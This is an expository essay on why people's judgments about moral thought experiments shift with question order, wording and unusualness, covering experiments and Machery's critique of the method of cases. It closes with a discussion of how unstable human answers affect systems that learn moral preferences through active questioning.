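None of these models explains why judging Footbridge first lowers people's ratings of Switch, while judging Switch first barely affects ratings of Footbridge. Wiegmann and Waldmann (2014), in *Transfer effects between moral dilemmas*, trace this to the causal structure of the stories. In Switch, diverting the train saves the people on the main track and, separately, kills the person on the side track. If the train broke down after changing tracks, the people on the main track would still be safe and the person on the side track would survive. A reader can therefore focus on the rescue or on the killing. In Footbridge, the man's death stops the train, so a reader can't trace how the push leads to the rescue without including the death.

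Wiegmann and Waldmann propose that the first case draws readers' attention to one causal path, which they then look for in the second case. Readers' judgment of the second case changes if that path can be considered separately from the others and people normally judge the two cases differently. On this account, reading Footbridge first can change the judgment of Switch because readers can focus on the killing alone, but the reverse order should have no such effect because the rescue in Footbridge can't be separated from the killing.

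They tested this with a new case, in which three people are on the track and their bodies would stop the train before it reached a fourth. Pushing the three off the track saves them but lets the train kill the fourth. Most people approve of this and disapprove of Footbridge, yet the theory predicts that neither case will affect judgments of the other, because each has only one path and the paths run in opposite directions. Among 138 people, the average rating for Footbridge was 2.1 out of 6 when it came first and 2.2 when it came second, and the average for the new case was 4.3 both times. If people were carrying over a strong emotion or trying to treat all deaths alike, at least one of these ratings should have changed with the order.

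The effect also carried over between different stories, about a burning building, a shark and poisonous gas. Cases with two paths scored 3.87 when they came first and 3.33 after a case like Footbridge. In another experiment, participants rated diverting the train on a scale from killing (1) to saving (6). The average was 3.95 when Switch came first and 3.13 when it followed Footbridge, which is fairly direct evidence that people had come to see the same act differently.

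The effect may not be strictly one-way. In all five of Wiegmann and Waldmann's comparisons, cases like Footbridge scored slightly higher when they came second. None of these differences was significant, but Schwitzgebel and Cushman found a small shift in the same direction with a much larger sample.

Mihailov, Hannikainen and Wiegmann (2023), in *Sacrificing objects instead of persons*, found a clearer limit to the theory. They replicated the usual pattern with people on the tracks, then replaced the people with teacups. In one version, somebody diverts a toy train so that it breaks one cup instead of five. In the other, somebody throws a cup at a toy truck to save five. The causal structures are the same as in Switch and Footbridge, but judging either case first now affected judgments of the other. Participants found diverting less acceptable after considering throwing, and throwing more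 acceptable after considering diverting. When they judged whether the person had broken a household rule against breaking cups, the order made no detectable difference. Mihailov and colleagues call the two-way effect a puzzle.

### A quantum model of question order

Some psychologists model order effects with mathematics borrowed from quantum physics, which lets them calculate probabilities when one measurement changes the result of the next. They don't need to assume that anything in the brain is a quantum process.

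Wang and Busemeyer (2013) represent a person's state of mind as an arrow, and each question as a set of axes for "yes" and "no". The closer the arrow lies to an axis, the likelier that answer is. Giving an answer turns the arrow onto the corresponding axis, and the person approaches the next question from there. In the simplest version, with only two dimensions, let θ be the angle between the "yes" axes of questions A and B. Someone who has just said yes to A will say yes to B with probability cos²θ, and someone who has just said no to A will say no to B with the same probability. The chance of giving the same answer to both questions is therefore cos²θ, whichever comes first. More complex versions of the model lead to the same equality, which is usually written in terms of different answers:

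P(A yes, then B no) + P(A no, then B yes) = P(B yes, then A no) + P(B no, then A yes)

Changing the order can change how many people say yes to each question, but not how many give different answers to the two. The equality has no adjustable numbers, so researchers can't tune it to fit their data. A Gallup poll on whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy shows how it works, with figures from SADO's *Quantum Theory Predicts Answers in Surveys* (2014):

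| | Clinton first | Gore first |
|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | 49% | 56% |
| Neither is honest | 28% | 21% |
| Only one is honest | 23% | 23% |

Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014) tested the equality on 70 national surveys, each with 651 to 3,006 participants, in *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*. Inside Science reports that the equality held in every survey where the two questions came back to back.

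This regularity is impressive, but it doesn't show that people lack an answer before they hear the question. *Classic-Probability Accounts Of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects In Human Judgments* offers an explanation based on ordinary probability, in which some people repeat their first answer. Suppose that everyone has a settled view of both men, but some respondents are reluctant to call one honest and the other not. Reluctant respondents who trust only Gore will say "no" twice if Clinton comes first and "yes" twice if Gore does. If they outnumber the reluctant respondents who trust only Clinton by 7% of the sample, the result is exactly the shift in the table. The share of people who give two different answers doesn't change, because the same people avoid doing so in either order.

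The one-way trolley effect also seems to violate the equality, but the model doesn't require the equality to hold when people receive new information between questions, as they do when each dilemma begins with a new story. If hardly anyone approves of pushing the man but disapproves of diverting the trolley, the approval rates that Lanteri and colleagues found imply that about 48% of people gave different answers to the two dilemmas when Switch came first and 30% when Footbridge did.

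The quantum model also predicts that answering B will make an earlier answer to A uncertain. *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements* objects that people can show an order effect and still repeat their answer to A, and that the standard version of the theory doesn't allow both. Busemeyer and Wang (2017), in *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?*, tested this by asking 325 people about A, then B, then A again, on 12 sets of issues. Their results supported the prediction that the second answer to A becomes uncertain.

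### Reasons for answers that people never gave

Zaller and Feldman asked half of their participants, just after they answered, what had gone through their minds. This assumes that people report the reasons behind their answer and don't think of new ones to justify it. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg used a questionnaire that worked like a magic trick to cast doubt on that assumption.

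Researchers asked 160 people how far they agreed with 12 moral statements, such as that the government should not be allowed to monitor email and internet traffic on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. When participants turned the page, glue on the back of the clipboard pulled off some of the statements and revealed new ones underneath. Two of the new statements meant the opposite of the originals, but the participants' ratings were still beside them. When participants read the statements aloud and explained their answers, 69% accepted at least one of the reversed statements, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. This effect is called choice blindness.

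Some participants may have noticed the change and been too polite to mention it. It is also reasonable to trust a form you have just filled in. But many people defended the reversed position convincingly, so a fluent explanation is weak evidence that someone held a view before being asked to explain it. This makes it harder to follow Keswani and colleagues' suggestion that researchers ask people for their reasons to find out whether they have really changed their minds.

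It also weakens part of the evidence for the sampling model. Remarks that people made after answering correlated with their answers at about 0.7 to 0.8, compared with about 0.4 for remarks made beforehand. Zaller and Feldman attribute much of this gap to coding errors, but people may also have been justifying the answer they had just given. If so, someone who changed their answer between interviews would have defended each side in turn, and would have seemed to have mixed considerations for that reason alone. Remarks made beforehand are safer evidence, and they show a smaller difference. Among people whose remarks were evenly split, 54% to 63% took the same side twice, compared with 73% to 88% of those whose remarks all favored one side.

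### Whether a stable value lies underneath

Zaller and Feldman deny that most people have a "true attitude" on most issues, but in their model a person's mix of considerations can still be stable. If it stays at 80% for yes and 20% for no, she will say yes about 80% of the time over many interviews, provided that she recalls one consideration each time and nothing around the question favours either side. Converse's critics believed that people have true attitudes and that surveys measure them with error. They would expect the same answers but would attribute the 20% that are no to measurement error, whereas for Zaller and Feldman those answers express something the person also believes.

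Simon and colleagues' results are the most favourable to the idea of a stable value, because ratings mostly drifted back to where they had started. A researcher could avoid the temporary distortion by measuring someone's preferences before a decision or well after it. Query theory has no such neutral moment. The memories may be stable, but a person has to consider one question first, and the theory gives no basis for calling either order correct. Averaging the answers from both orders would be a reasonable compromise, but the person might not express that average value in either order.

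Wiegmann and Waldmann's theory leaves a similar choice for Switch. People who judge it alone usually see a rescue, and people who have just read Footbridge are more likely to see a killing. Both descriptions are accurate. The rescue reading is the default, but that doesn't make it a better guide to what someone values, since a person who has considered both cases has noticed something about Switch they might otherwise have missed. The quantum model goes furthest, because it allows a person to have no definite answer until they give one. But as the Clinton and Gore figures show, people with settled views could produce the same equality, so we can't tell from the survey data whether people had definite answers before they were asked.

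## The argument that unusual cases lie beyond reliable judgment

Well before most of these experiments, some philosophers doubted that people have an answer to give when a question is strange enough. In 1972, W. V. Quine reviewed a debate about personal identity that relied on science fiction. He objected that anyone who asks what would make someone the same person in unprecedented circumstances is assuming that words have a force beyond what past needs have given them. People use "the same person" to keep track of friends and debtors, whose memories stay in one body. If a machine moved a debtor's memories to another body, as in Bernard Williams's story, past use of the phrase might not settle who owed the money.

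Jerry Fodor had raised a related problem in *On Knowing What We Would Say* (1964). Philosophers often ask what we would say if some familiar belief turned out to be false, and Fodor argued that speaking a language well doesn't enable anyone to know the answer. To borrow an example from Hilary Putnam, suppose scientists discovered that all cats were robots. People might say that there had never been any cats, or that cats were not animals. Their choice could depend on what else the scientists found, so anyone who answers confidently today is partly guessing at their own future behaviour.

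Kathleen Wilkes, in *Real People* (1988), wanted philosophers to discuss personal identity without imaginary people. In one popular story, people split in two like amoebae. Wilkes asked how often they would split and whether they could predict it. The answers would affect marriage, property and punishment, and therefore much of what readers understand a person to be. Readers of the story don't know what else stays the same, whereas a physicist who imagines a frictionless surface does.

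### Machery's argument

In *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* (2017), Edouard Machery drew on experiments to argue that philosophers should largely give up the method of cases, which means testing theories against judgments about real or imagined situations. He doesn't think this method uses a special faculty of intuition. On his view, people decide whether Mr. Truetemp knows the temperature with the same ability they use to decide whether a colleague knows the time of a meeting. Machery considers that ability generally reliable, so he has to explain why it would fail on philosophers' cases. He blames three "disturbing characteristics", which Hawke and Schoonen (2020), in *Are Gettier cases disturbing?*, describe in detail:

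| Characteristic | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unusualness | Ordinary life gives no practice in judging such situations | Spending a lifetime in an experience machine |
| Atypicality | Features that normally go together come apart | A violent act that does more good than harm |
| Entanglement | Details that only make the story vivid affect the judgment | The size of the man on the footbridge |

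Unusual cases are hard to judge reliably if people use shortcuts. Violence nearly always does more harm than good, so a person can condemn it without working out whether they object to the violence or the harm. In Footbridge they have to decide which matters more, and their experience gives them no practice at that.

Dixon (2024), in *X-Phi within its proper bounds*, quotes the argument premise by premise. With Machery's supporting reasons added, it runs roughly as follows:

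1. Judgments about most of the philosophical cases that experimenters have tested are unreliable, because they vary with people's backgrounds or with how the experimenters present the case.
2. The disturbing characteristics cause this unreliability.
3. Philosophical cases typically have these characteristics, because theories that agree about ordinary cases can be told apart only by unusual ones.
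4. Judgments about most philosophical cases, including untested ones, are therefore probably unreliable.
5. When most judgments of some kind are probably unreliable, people should suspend all judgments of that kind, except those they know to be exceptions.

Machery concludes that philosophers should suspend judgment about a case unless they know that people can judge it reliably. He then argues that no method other than judging cases can establish what knowledge or right action must be in every possible situation, which would leave philosophers unable to answer many traditional questions.

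Dixon supports the first premise partly with a study in which men were about twice as likely as women to enter the experience machine. Even with that difference, most people of both sexes would have refused if the figures were, for example, 16% and 8%. The premise also looks weaker than it did in 2017, since larger replications have found little or no effect of presentation order on judgments about Mr. Truetemp.

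### Theories that agree until the cases turn strange

Scott Alexander's 2018 essay *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* explains why someone might need extreme cases to tell moral theories apart. People with a strong grip tend to have strong arms, but the person with the strongest grip in the world probably doesn't have the strongest arms. If two normally distributed measures have a correlation of r, someone who is z standard deviations above average on one will on average be rz above on the other. The expected gap is

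z − rz = (1 − r)z

With a correlation of 0.9, the gap is 0.1 for someone slightly above average (z = 1) and 0.4 for someone exceptional (z = 4).

Alexander thinks moral theories behave similarly, and compares them to the train lines around San Francisco. Several lines share a track through the city and separate only after crossing the bay, so a passenger who stays in the city doesn't need to know which line they are on. Someone who cares only about pleasure and someone who cares about obeying God can agree on most everyday questions, such as whether to steal from a neighbour. But if they had unlimited power to redesign the world, they would want very different things.

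This supports Machery's claim that theories disagree about unusual cases, but it suggests a different explanation of why people struggle to judge them. Machery thinks people's judgment is unreliable in such cases, whereas Alexander suspects that a lifetime of cases where the theories agree may never have determined which theory a person holds, even about their own values. Alexander's view is closer to Quine's.

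Critics reply that philosophers can often do without such cases. Cappelen, in *Experimental Philosophy Without Intuitions*, points out that Machery generalises about hundreds of thousands of papers without examining them in detail. Strohminger, in a review of Machery's book that is also titled *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds*, describes a route to necessary truths that Saul Kripke made famous. Chemists discovered that water is H₂O. If one also knows that this is necessarily true if it is true at all, one can infer that water could not have been anything else. Drawing that inference doesn't require judging an unusual case, although Kripke did use imaginary situations to defend such conclusions.

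A better reply for moral theories is that they often give conflicting verdicts on ordinary cases too. The kidney pairs, for example, were realistic, and people still disagreed about the hard ones. The third premise therefore conflates edge cases with far-fetched ones. A philosopher needs an edge case to tell two rules apart by their verdicts, but it doesn't have to be far-fetched.

### A famous case with ordinary parts

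In 1963, Edmund Gettier published two counterexamples to the view that knowledge is justified true belief. Hawke and Schoonen discuss a modern one, called Hospital. Paul's wife, Mary Jones, is late home from work, so he phones a hospital and learns that a patient named Mary Jones has arrived after a car crash. The patient is a different Mary Jones, but his wife has had a heart attack and is in another hospital. Paul's belief that his wife is in hospital is justified and true, yet most people say that he doesn't know it.

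In surveys covering 23 countries and 16 languages, Machery and colleagues themselves found that between 70% and 90% of respondents denied that Paul knew, except in one small sample. In a separate comparison, the figures were 86% in the United States, 88% in India, 91% in Japan and 95% in Brazil.

Hawke and Schoonen argue that readers can judge Hospital in parts, so the case isn't disturbing. In the first part, Paul phones a hospital that has no information about his wife, and a shared name misleads him. Nobody learns anything about a person this way, wherever that person is. In the second part, his wife is in another hospital, which makes his belief true. Each part is mundane, and combining them makes the story unlikely without making either part harder to judge. People cope with coincidences all the time. If two colleagues read about an election result in the same copy of a newspaper, in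 the same doctor's waiting room, both still know who won.

The case does separate features that normally go together, namely a justified true belief and a source that has information about the matter. But people often distinguish justification from truth too. A passenger who trusts the timetable reasonably believes that the train will leave at nine, and if it leaves at ten, nobody says that the passenger knew. An unusual case doesn't make judgment unreliable when it lacks a feature whose absence people routinely treat as decisive.

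Machery had anticipated that some philosophical cases would lack the disturbing characteristics, and said he was describing a tendency. Hawke and Schoonen answer that Gettier's cases are among the most influential in philosophy, so he can't treat them as oddities. Machery never drew a random sample of philosophical cases, so nobody knows whether Hospital or Footbridge is more typical.

### Orange elephants and ordinary mistakes

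Cappelen argues against the idea that unusualness makes judgment unreliable. In his example, a room contains two pink elephants, one orange elephant and one grey elephant, and seven more orange elephants walk in. Nobody has met an orange elephant, but everyone can work out that the room now contains eight orange elephants.

In his book, Machery answered an earlier version of this objection by saying that the colour of elephants isn't "germane" when one is only counting them. Cappelen replies that colour is obviously germane to a question about how many elephants are orange, and that Machery never explains what the word means. Cappelen adds that Machery must be able to judge reliably which situations are unusual, or he couldn't apply his own theory to philosophers' cases.

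The elephant example shows that unusualness isn't enough to make a judgment unreliable. But a strange setting might still interfere with a hard question even if it makes no difference to an easy one. Machery could therefore keep a weaker claim about cases that are both unusual and difficult. He would need evidence that strangeness makes judgments about these cases less reliable than difficulty alone would, and the experiments so far don't settle that.

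In *Responses to Herman Cappelen and Jennifer Nado*, Machery (2020) argues that even if Cappelen were right about all three characteristics, this would show only that Machery had failed to identify the features that make judgments unreliable, not that there are no such features. That is true, but without the disturbing characteristics he loses his reason for extending the results from tested cases to untested ones. If he doesn't know what went wrong in the tested cases, he can't tell which other cases share the fault, or whether philosophers could avoid it.

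Timothy Williamson thinks that doubts like Machery's apply to too many judgments. Almost any event is improbable when described in enough detail, so a general distrust of judgments about improbable situations would extend to most judgments about ordinary life. People also make mistakes about everyday cases, and nobody concludes that we should stop judging those cases. Williamson still accepts that far-fetched scenarios may call for extra caution.

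Machery needs everyday judgment to be better than judgment about philosophers' cases. Lewis, in another review that shares the book's title, *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds*, objects that Machery asserts this without evidence. Machery says that people agree about everyday situations, but he didn't investigate whether order, wording and background affect those judgments too. They sometimes do. Order affected judgments about lying to the buyer of a used car, and repeated answers about policies and kidney patients varied considerably. If this much variation were reason enough to suspend judgment, people would also have to stop judging many ordinary matters. Machery could accept that for the hard ones, but his argument would then be about difficulty, and he could no longer single out the unusual cases that philosophers invent.

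### Unreliable on average

To decide whether presentation or background makes judgments unreliable, Machery looks at how mixed the answers are once everyone is counted together. Let x and y be the shares of people who give a certain answer under two conditions, with equal numbers in each. The influence of the condition is |x − y|, while the overall share is (x + y)/2. Hawke and Schoonen show that these can point in opposite directions. The table adds the order experiments on Switch to their examples:

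| | First condition | Second condition | Difference | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 100% | 70% | 30 points | 85% |
| Invented example | 52% | 48% | 4 points | 50% |
| Hospital and a stopped-clock case | 85% | 63% | 22 points | 74% |
| Switch, judged first or later (Lanteri) | 94% | 78% | 16 points | 86% |
| Switch, judged first or last (Wiegmann) | 68% | 32% | 36 points | 50% |

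In the stopped-clock case, someone reads the right time from a clock that happens to have stopped at exactly that time. Across this case and Hospital, 74% of answers denied that the person knew, which is fairly broad agreement. Judgments about Switch appear reliable enough on Lanteri's figures but very unreliable on Wiegmann's.

If a question has one right answer and a group splits evenly on it, about half of the group must be wrong, so the group is unreliable. The split doesn't show that any particular person is unreliable, since each may have a settled view.

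An average over many cases can also hide reliable ones. If people judged all Gettier cases haphazardly, it would be very surprising for respondents in so many countries to agree about Hospital. The better explanation is that people judge only some of these cases reliably. Everyone could be making the same mistake about Hospital, but Machery trusts ordinary judgment about ordinary situations, so he would need a specific reason to think they are.

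Machery compares philosophical cases to eggs. If some eggs from a brand carry salmonella, it is sensible to stop eating that brand, even if many of its eggs are fine. Hawke and Schoonen answer with a scare in the Netherlands in 2017, when an insecticide contaminated large numbers of eggs. Dutch eggs carry a printed code, so the authorities could list the suspect codes and advise people to be careful, without telling everyone to stop eating eggs. This comparison supports Hawke and Schoonen only if philosophers have a similar way to identify suspect cases. Philosophers can see that a story about zombies is exotic and that Hospital isn't, but nobody can tell by inspecting a story which details are affecting their verdict.

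### What an earlier case can teach

Machery counts order effects as a sign of unreliability, but Horne and Livengood (2017) argue in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism* that many of them could be signs of learning. They distinguish updating effects, in which people answer each case as they reach it, from genuine ordering effects, which remain after people have seen every case. If a person's reaction to one case is evidence about a moral principle, it can reasonably influence their next judgment.

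With invented numbers, suppose that a reader begins with even odds that killing is wrong even when it saves more lives. Her reaction to Footbridge multiplies the odds by 4, and her reaction to Switch halves them. By Bayes' rule, her confidence in the principle changes like this:

| | Switch first | Footbridge first |
|---|---|---|
| When she judges Switch | 33% | 67% |
| When she judges Footbridge | 67% | 80% |
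| After both cases | 67% | 67% |

She will judge Switch much more harshly if Footbridge comes first, and Footbridge slightly more leniently if it comes second. This resembles the pattern in the trolley experiments, but she makes no error. She ends up with the same view in either order because 4 × ½ equals ½ × 4.

An experimenter could test this explanation by asking about both cases again at the end. Wiegmann and colleagues didn't let participants go back, so anyone who learned something from Footbridge couldn't apply it to an earlier answer about Switch. Schwitzgebel and Cushman came closer to this test by asking about principles after both cases. An order effect at that point would count against innocent learning, but the one they found in 2012 didn't replicate.

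Updating explains order effects in newcomers better than in philosophers. Someone who has known both cases for years has little to learn from rereading them, but the order affected philosophers who already knew the cases as much as it affected everyone else. Even when updating does cause the effect, it doesn't prove that readers reasoned well, because they may have learned the wrong lesson from the first case.

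Horne and Livengood also warn that a rule against trusting any judgment affected by order would rule out trusting perception, memory, testimony and careful deliberation. Order affects all of them, sometimes for good reason, since a laugh followed by a scowl is different evidence from the reverse. A defender of Machery can avoid this problem by objecting only to large effects that have no such justification, but would then have to measure the effects case by case.

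### Narrower versions of the argument

Some critics say that Machery's argument undermines itself. Strohminger notes that Machery defines the method of cases so broadly that his own judgments about surveys may count as uses of it. Dixon focuses on the premise that unreliable judgments are seriously defective. Epistemologists who accept this premise presumably do so partly because of philosophical cases, which Machery tells them to set aside. This objection seems weaker than the others. People discard readings from a faulty thermometer without consulting a theory of knowledge, and Machery may need only that kind of everyday caution to begin his argument.

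Weinberg and Alexander (2020), experimental philosophers who have their own worries about the method of cases, don't think current experiments can establish the unreliability that Machery needs. (Joshua Alexander co-authored the original Truetemp study.) They want philosophers to reform the method, and to ask whether it is a sensible way to conduct an inquiry as well as whether its results are usually true. The reform could be modest. In *Finding the Bounds of Machery's Critique*, Akagi (2019), who is mostly sympathetic to Machery, suggests that journals might ask authors to support a verdict on a case with other arguments or with data. Akagi also notes that the critique doesn't apply to cases that merely illustrate a claim or provoke thought.

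Hawke and Schoonen think a narrower version of the argument may succeed, on which we should suspend judgment only about exotic cases, those that could happen only in a world very different from this one. Philosophers could keep using Hospital, but they might have to give up theories about what holds in every possible world. In experiments, however, judgments about more exotic cases aren't consistently less stable. Switch has one of the best-established order effects, and it involves only a railway, a lever and some people on the tracks. Truetemp, which involves a brain implant, is much stranger, but judgments about it proved less sensitive to order than philosophers had thought.

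Judgments might also be unstable because some cases have no correct answer. *The Reliability of Case Judgments*, a blog post, proposes that a word refers to whatever its users would apply it to if they thought clearly and had all the relevant evidence. On this view, if their answers about a case would stay unstable even then, there is no fact about whether the word applies. If Mr. Truetemp is such a case, a person who wavers over him is not making an error. This proposal makes Quine's remark more exact. However, no experiment has come close to those ideal conditions, so the instability found so far could still be ordinary confusion.

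### Changing one thing at a time

Machery himself compares philosophers' strange cases to scientists' artificial experiments. Natural events seldom distinguish between two good theories, so scientists create conditions in which the theories predict different results. Defenders of such cases take this comparison as a reason to use them.

James Rachels used the method in 1975 to ask whether killing is worse than letting someone die. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath to get an inheritance. Jones goes in to do the same, but the boy slips, hits his head and drowns while Jones watches, ready to push him back under. The motive and the outcome are the same, so any moral difference should come from the difference between killing and letting die. Rachels thought there was none. Real killings and real failures to help usually differ in motive, certainty and the sacrifice required, so comparing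 them can't isolate the distinction as neatly.

The bath case is grim but could happen. Judith Thomson's 1971 defence of abortion used a much stranger one. You wake up to find that a group of music lovers has connected your kidneys to an unconscious violinist, who will die unless you stay connected for nine months. The violinist is clearly a person with a right to life, so the question is whether that right includes the use of your body. Debates about abortion tend to mix this question up with the status of the fetus. The strangeness of the case may help, because readers are unlikely to already have a political position on it.

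Even so, a thought experiment works only if the reader accepts its conditions. A philosopher can't check what a reader has imagined the way a chemist can check the temperature of a flask, and many people turned down the experience machine for reasons the story had excluded. Rewriting the story can make this less likely, as when Rowland made both of Boris's possible lives equally happy. But Wilkes's complaint is harder to answer when the missing background is an entire society of people who divide like amoebae.

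A comparison that isolates one factor may also fail to generalise. Shelly Kagan pointed out in *The Additive Fallacy* (1988) that philosophers often assume a factor adds the same amount of wrongness wherever it appears. Smith and Jones both want a child dead for money, and their motive may be so bad that it hides the difference between killing and letting die. One can test for this by repeating the comparison with two doctors who both want to end a patient's suffering, where one gives a lethal injection and the other withholds treatment. If the doctors seem to differ morally but Smith and Jones don't, the distinction may matter in medicine even though it makes no difference in the case of Smith and Jones.

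## What unstable answers do to a system that learns from edge cases

A philosopher can set aside a verdict about a strange case if they distrust it, but a learning system that queries people for verdicts will normally count each one as evidence for one rule and against another. The resulting harm depends on whether the error in the verdicts is random or systematic, and on how the system uses the rule it learns.

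### The price of a doubtful answer

Suppose that a person answers a yes-or-no question wrongly with probability e, independently each time, where "wrong" means different from their usual answer. A learner can repeat the question and go with the majority. To keep the chance of a wrong majority below d, it needs about

n = ln(1/d) / (2(½ − e)²)

repetitions. With d set at 5%, the numbers are:

| Chance that a single answer is wrong | Repetitions |
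|---|---|
| 5% | 8 |
| 15% | 13 |
| 30% | 38 |
| 40% | 150 |
| 45% | 600 |
| 49% | about 15,000 |

The formula gives an upper limit on the number of repetitions needed. An exact calculation gives 5 repetitions at a 15% error rate and about 270 at 45%, but the pattern is the same. Each time the gap between the error rate and 50% halves, the number of repetitions needed roughly quadruples.

People in the larger kidney study departed from their usual choice up to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, so this formula requires at most 17 repetitions. But someone who sees the same two patients 17 times in an afternoon will remember what they said, so the answers won't be independent. Asking 17 different people instead would show what most of them think, which may differ from what any one of them thinks.

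A learner that chooses its own questions tends to end up in the lower rows of the table. For example, a learner might want to know how many lives a sacrifice must save before a certain person approves of it. The person's turning point is about 20, but the learner knows only that it lies between 1 and 1,000. It always asks about the middle of the remaining range, so it asks about 500 lives, then 250, 125, 63, 32, 16, 24 and 20. The first few questions are easy for the person because the numbers are far from 20. As the learner's estimate improves, its questions get closer to 20, where the person can hardly decide. A learner that picked numbers at random would mostly ask easy questions, but it would learn very little from most of them.

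Many mathematical models of noisy answers give every answer the same chance of being wrong. *Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (2026) sets up a test of question-choosing in which errors become more likely as a case gets closer to a reference boundary. The kidney data suggest the second assumption is more realistic, since people were less consistent about pairs that were close by their own standards.

The problem also arises when a computer program supplies the answers. *BFBrain* (2023) describes a neural network that learned a property of physical theories from an approximate checking program. The program made most of its mistakes near the boundary between theories with the property and those without it, so methods that selected the cases the network was least sure of collected many wrong labels. Another method selected cases where the network's possible answers were confident but conflicting, and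 these tended to lie further from the boundary. In many tests, the network trained this way was considerably more accurate than the program that labeled its training cases.

*Asking Easy Questions* (2019) applies the same idea to robots that learn from people's preferences. It scores a possible question Q by

H(answer | Q) − E[H(answer | Q, values)]

where H measures uncertainty. The first term is the learner's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is how uncertain the person would be when answering, averaged over the values they might have. The best question is one whose answer the learner can't predict but the person can easily give. With two candidate rules at even odds, and uncertainty in bits (one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss), three questions might compare like this:

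| Chance of "yes" under rule 1 | Chance of "yes" under rule 2 | Learner's uncertainty | Person's uncertainty | Information gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 95% | 5% | 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 55% | 45% | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

According to *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), an older method called volume removal looked only for questions whose answers were hard to predict. It could therefore ask unhelpful questions like the one in the first row, on which the person is torn.

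The last row shows the limits of the improvement. Once the remaining rules differ only slightly, every question that could separate them is hard for the person, and the learner can only calculate that asking isn't worth the effort. This is often acceptable, because a person who is nearly indifferent between two options loses little if the system picks the wrong one. It is less acceptable when the person is torn between two strong moral reasons, or when the choice decides which of two patients gets a kidney. The method also calculates the person's uncertainty from the learner's model of them. If that model leaves out the effect of wording, the learner may predict a confident, informative answer and get one produced by the wording.

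### When the question favours an answer

Suppose a learner is deciding which of two rules a person follows, and starts with even odds. It assumes the person will say yes to a certain question 80% of the time under rule 1 and 20% of the time under rule 2. The person follows rule 2, but the wording of the question leads them to say yes 60% of the time.

Each yes multiplies the odds in favour of rule 1 by 0.8/0.2, which is 4, and each no divides them by 4. The odds after any number of answers are therefore

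4^(number of yes answers − number of no answers)

Ten typical answers contain six yeses and four noes, so the odds are 4², or 16 to 1, in favour of the wrong rule. The odds grow to 256 to 1 after twenty answers and about a trillion to one after a hundred, so collecting more answers makes this error worse, whereas it would have corrected random error.

Now suppose that the same person says yes only 10% of the time under an opposite wording. If the learner uses each wording for half of its questions, the overall rate of yeses falls to 35%. Twenty typical answers then contain seven yeses and thirteen noes, which favour rule 2 by odds of 4⁶, or 4,096, to 1.

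Mixing wordings works only if someone suspects that the wording matters and finds a second wording that pushes the other way. The two pushes also have to be similar enough in strength. Without either push, this person would say yes 20% of the time, so the first wording added 40 percentage points and the second removed only 10. The mixture still gave the right verdict because the average, 35%, is below half. If the first wording had raised the figure to 95%, the average would have been 52.5%, and the learner would again have settled on the wrong rule. Mixing also doesn't correct a bias that all the wordings share, such as leaving out the answer the person wants to give.

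Most importantly, the calculation assumes that the person follows rule 2 whatever the wording. If they had no rule before the question, the mixture would have no 20% to approach, and the average would depend on which wordings the researchers happened to write and how often they used each one.

Wording can mislead the learner more easily in hard cases. In the example, it had to shift answers by more than 30 points to do so. If the two rules had predicted 55% and 45% instead, a shift of just over 5 points would have been enough. After correction for publication bias, the average effect of wording on choices like those in the disease problem was roughly the difference between 54% and 46%. A learner that asks hundreds of questions about a hard case may therefore remove the random error and still be wrong because of a modest framing effect.

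The learner could have detected the problem. If rule 1 and the learner's assumptions were correct, a hundred answers should contain about 80 yeses, give or take 4, and the actual count of 60 is far outside that range. But 60 is even further from the 20 that rule 2 predicts, so a learner that only compares the rules with each other will choose rule 1 with great confidence, although neither rule fits. The KWIK guarantee fails here because the list of candidates doesn't include the true description of the person, "rule 2 plus a push from the wording".

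Statistical models can include a separate term for each rater or each question, which Ghafouri and colleagues describe as the strongest defence of current practice. They agree that such models are available, but object that treating non-attitudes and constructed judgments as noise of different sizes would hide the difference between them. They also acknowledge that nobody has shown whether filtering or reweighting ratings by consistency makes a reward model better. Adding a term for wording can help only if the learner has asked the question in more than one way, since a single wording gives it no way to separate the wording's effect from the rater's preference.

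### Simulated people who change their minds

In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues simulated several kinds of unstable respondent to find out when choosing questions is still better than asking at random. Each simulated person compared pairs of cases, such as two patients, by weighting each feature and adding up the results. The learner asked up to 50 questions and then predicted the person's choices on 1,000 new pairs. One active method asked about the pair closest to its current estimate of the person's decision boundary. The other, a Bayesian method, asked the questions it expected to give the most information. The researchers averaged the results over 50 simulated people in each setting.

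| What happened to the simulated person | Better active method compared with random questions |
|---|---|
| Weights had not changed yet | Better |
| Weights changed once, 5 features | Often better again after a period of recovery |
| Weights changed after 20 or 30 questions, 10 features | In many cases the same or worse |
| Decided by a few if-then rules | Slightly better with many features, the same or worse with few |
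| A few features interacted | Better |
| Random noise in each answer | Better, even with a lot of noise |
| Slightly different weights for each question | About the same |

Some simulated people began by weighing every feature and later considered only the most important one, some did the opposite, and some adopted entirely new weights. When people with five features simplified after ten questions, the Bayesian method regained its lead over random questioning within about ten more. With ten features and a later change, neither active method regained its lead by the fiftieth question. Recovery was worst after a complete change of weights.

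A change of mind harms active methods more because they use earlier answers both to estimate the person's weights and to decide what to ask next. In the search for the person's turning point, a mistaken "no" to the question about 32 lives would make the learner look only between 32 and 63, and it would never ask about 20 again. Random questions continue to cover the whole range, so some will still be useful after a change.

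Kagan argues that moral factors don't simply add up. If the weight of one feature depends on another, a learner that only adds weights can at best find the sum that comes closest to the person's judgments. Keswani and colleagues found that choosing which questions to ask helped when there were few such interactions, but helped less as the person's way of deciding moved further from the one the learner assumed. The same was true when the person relied on features the learner couldn't see.

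Noise in each answer resembles the measurement error that Converse's critics described in survey answers, and weights that vary from question to question resemble Zaller and Feldman's sampling of considerations. If Zaller and Feldman are right about moral questions, active learning may lose most of its advantage.

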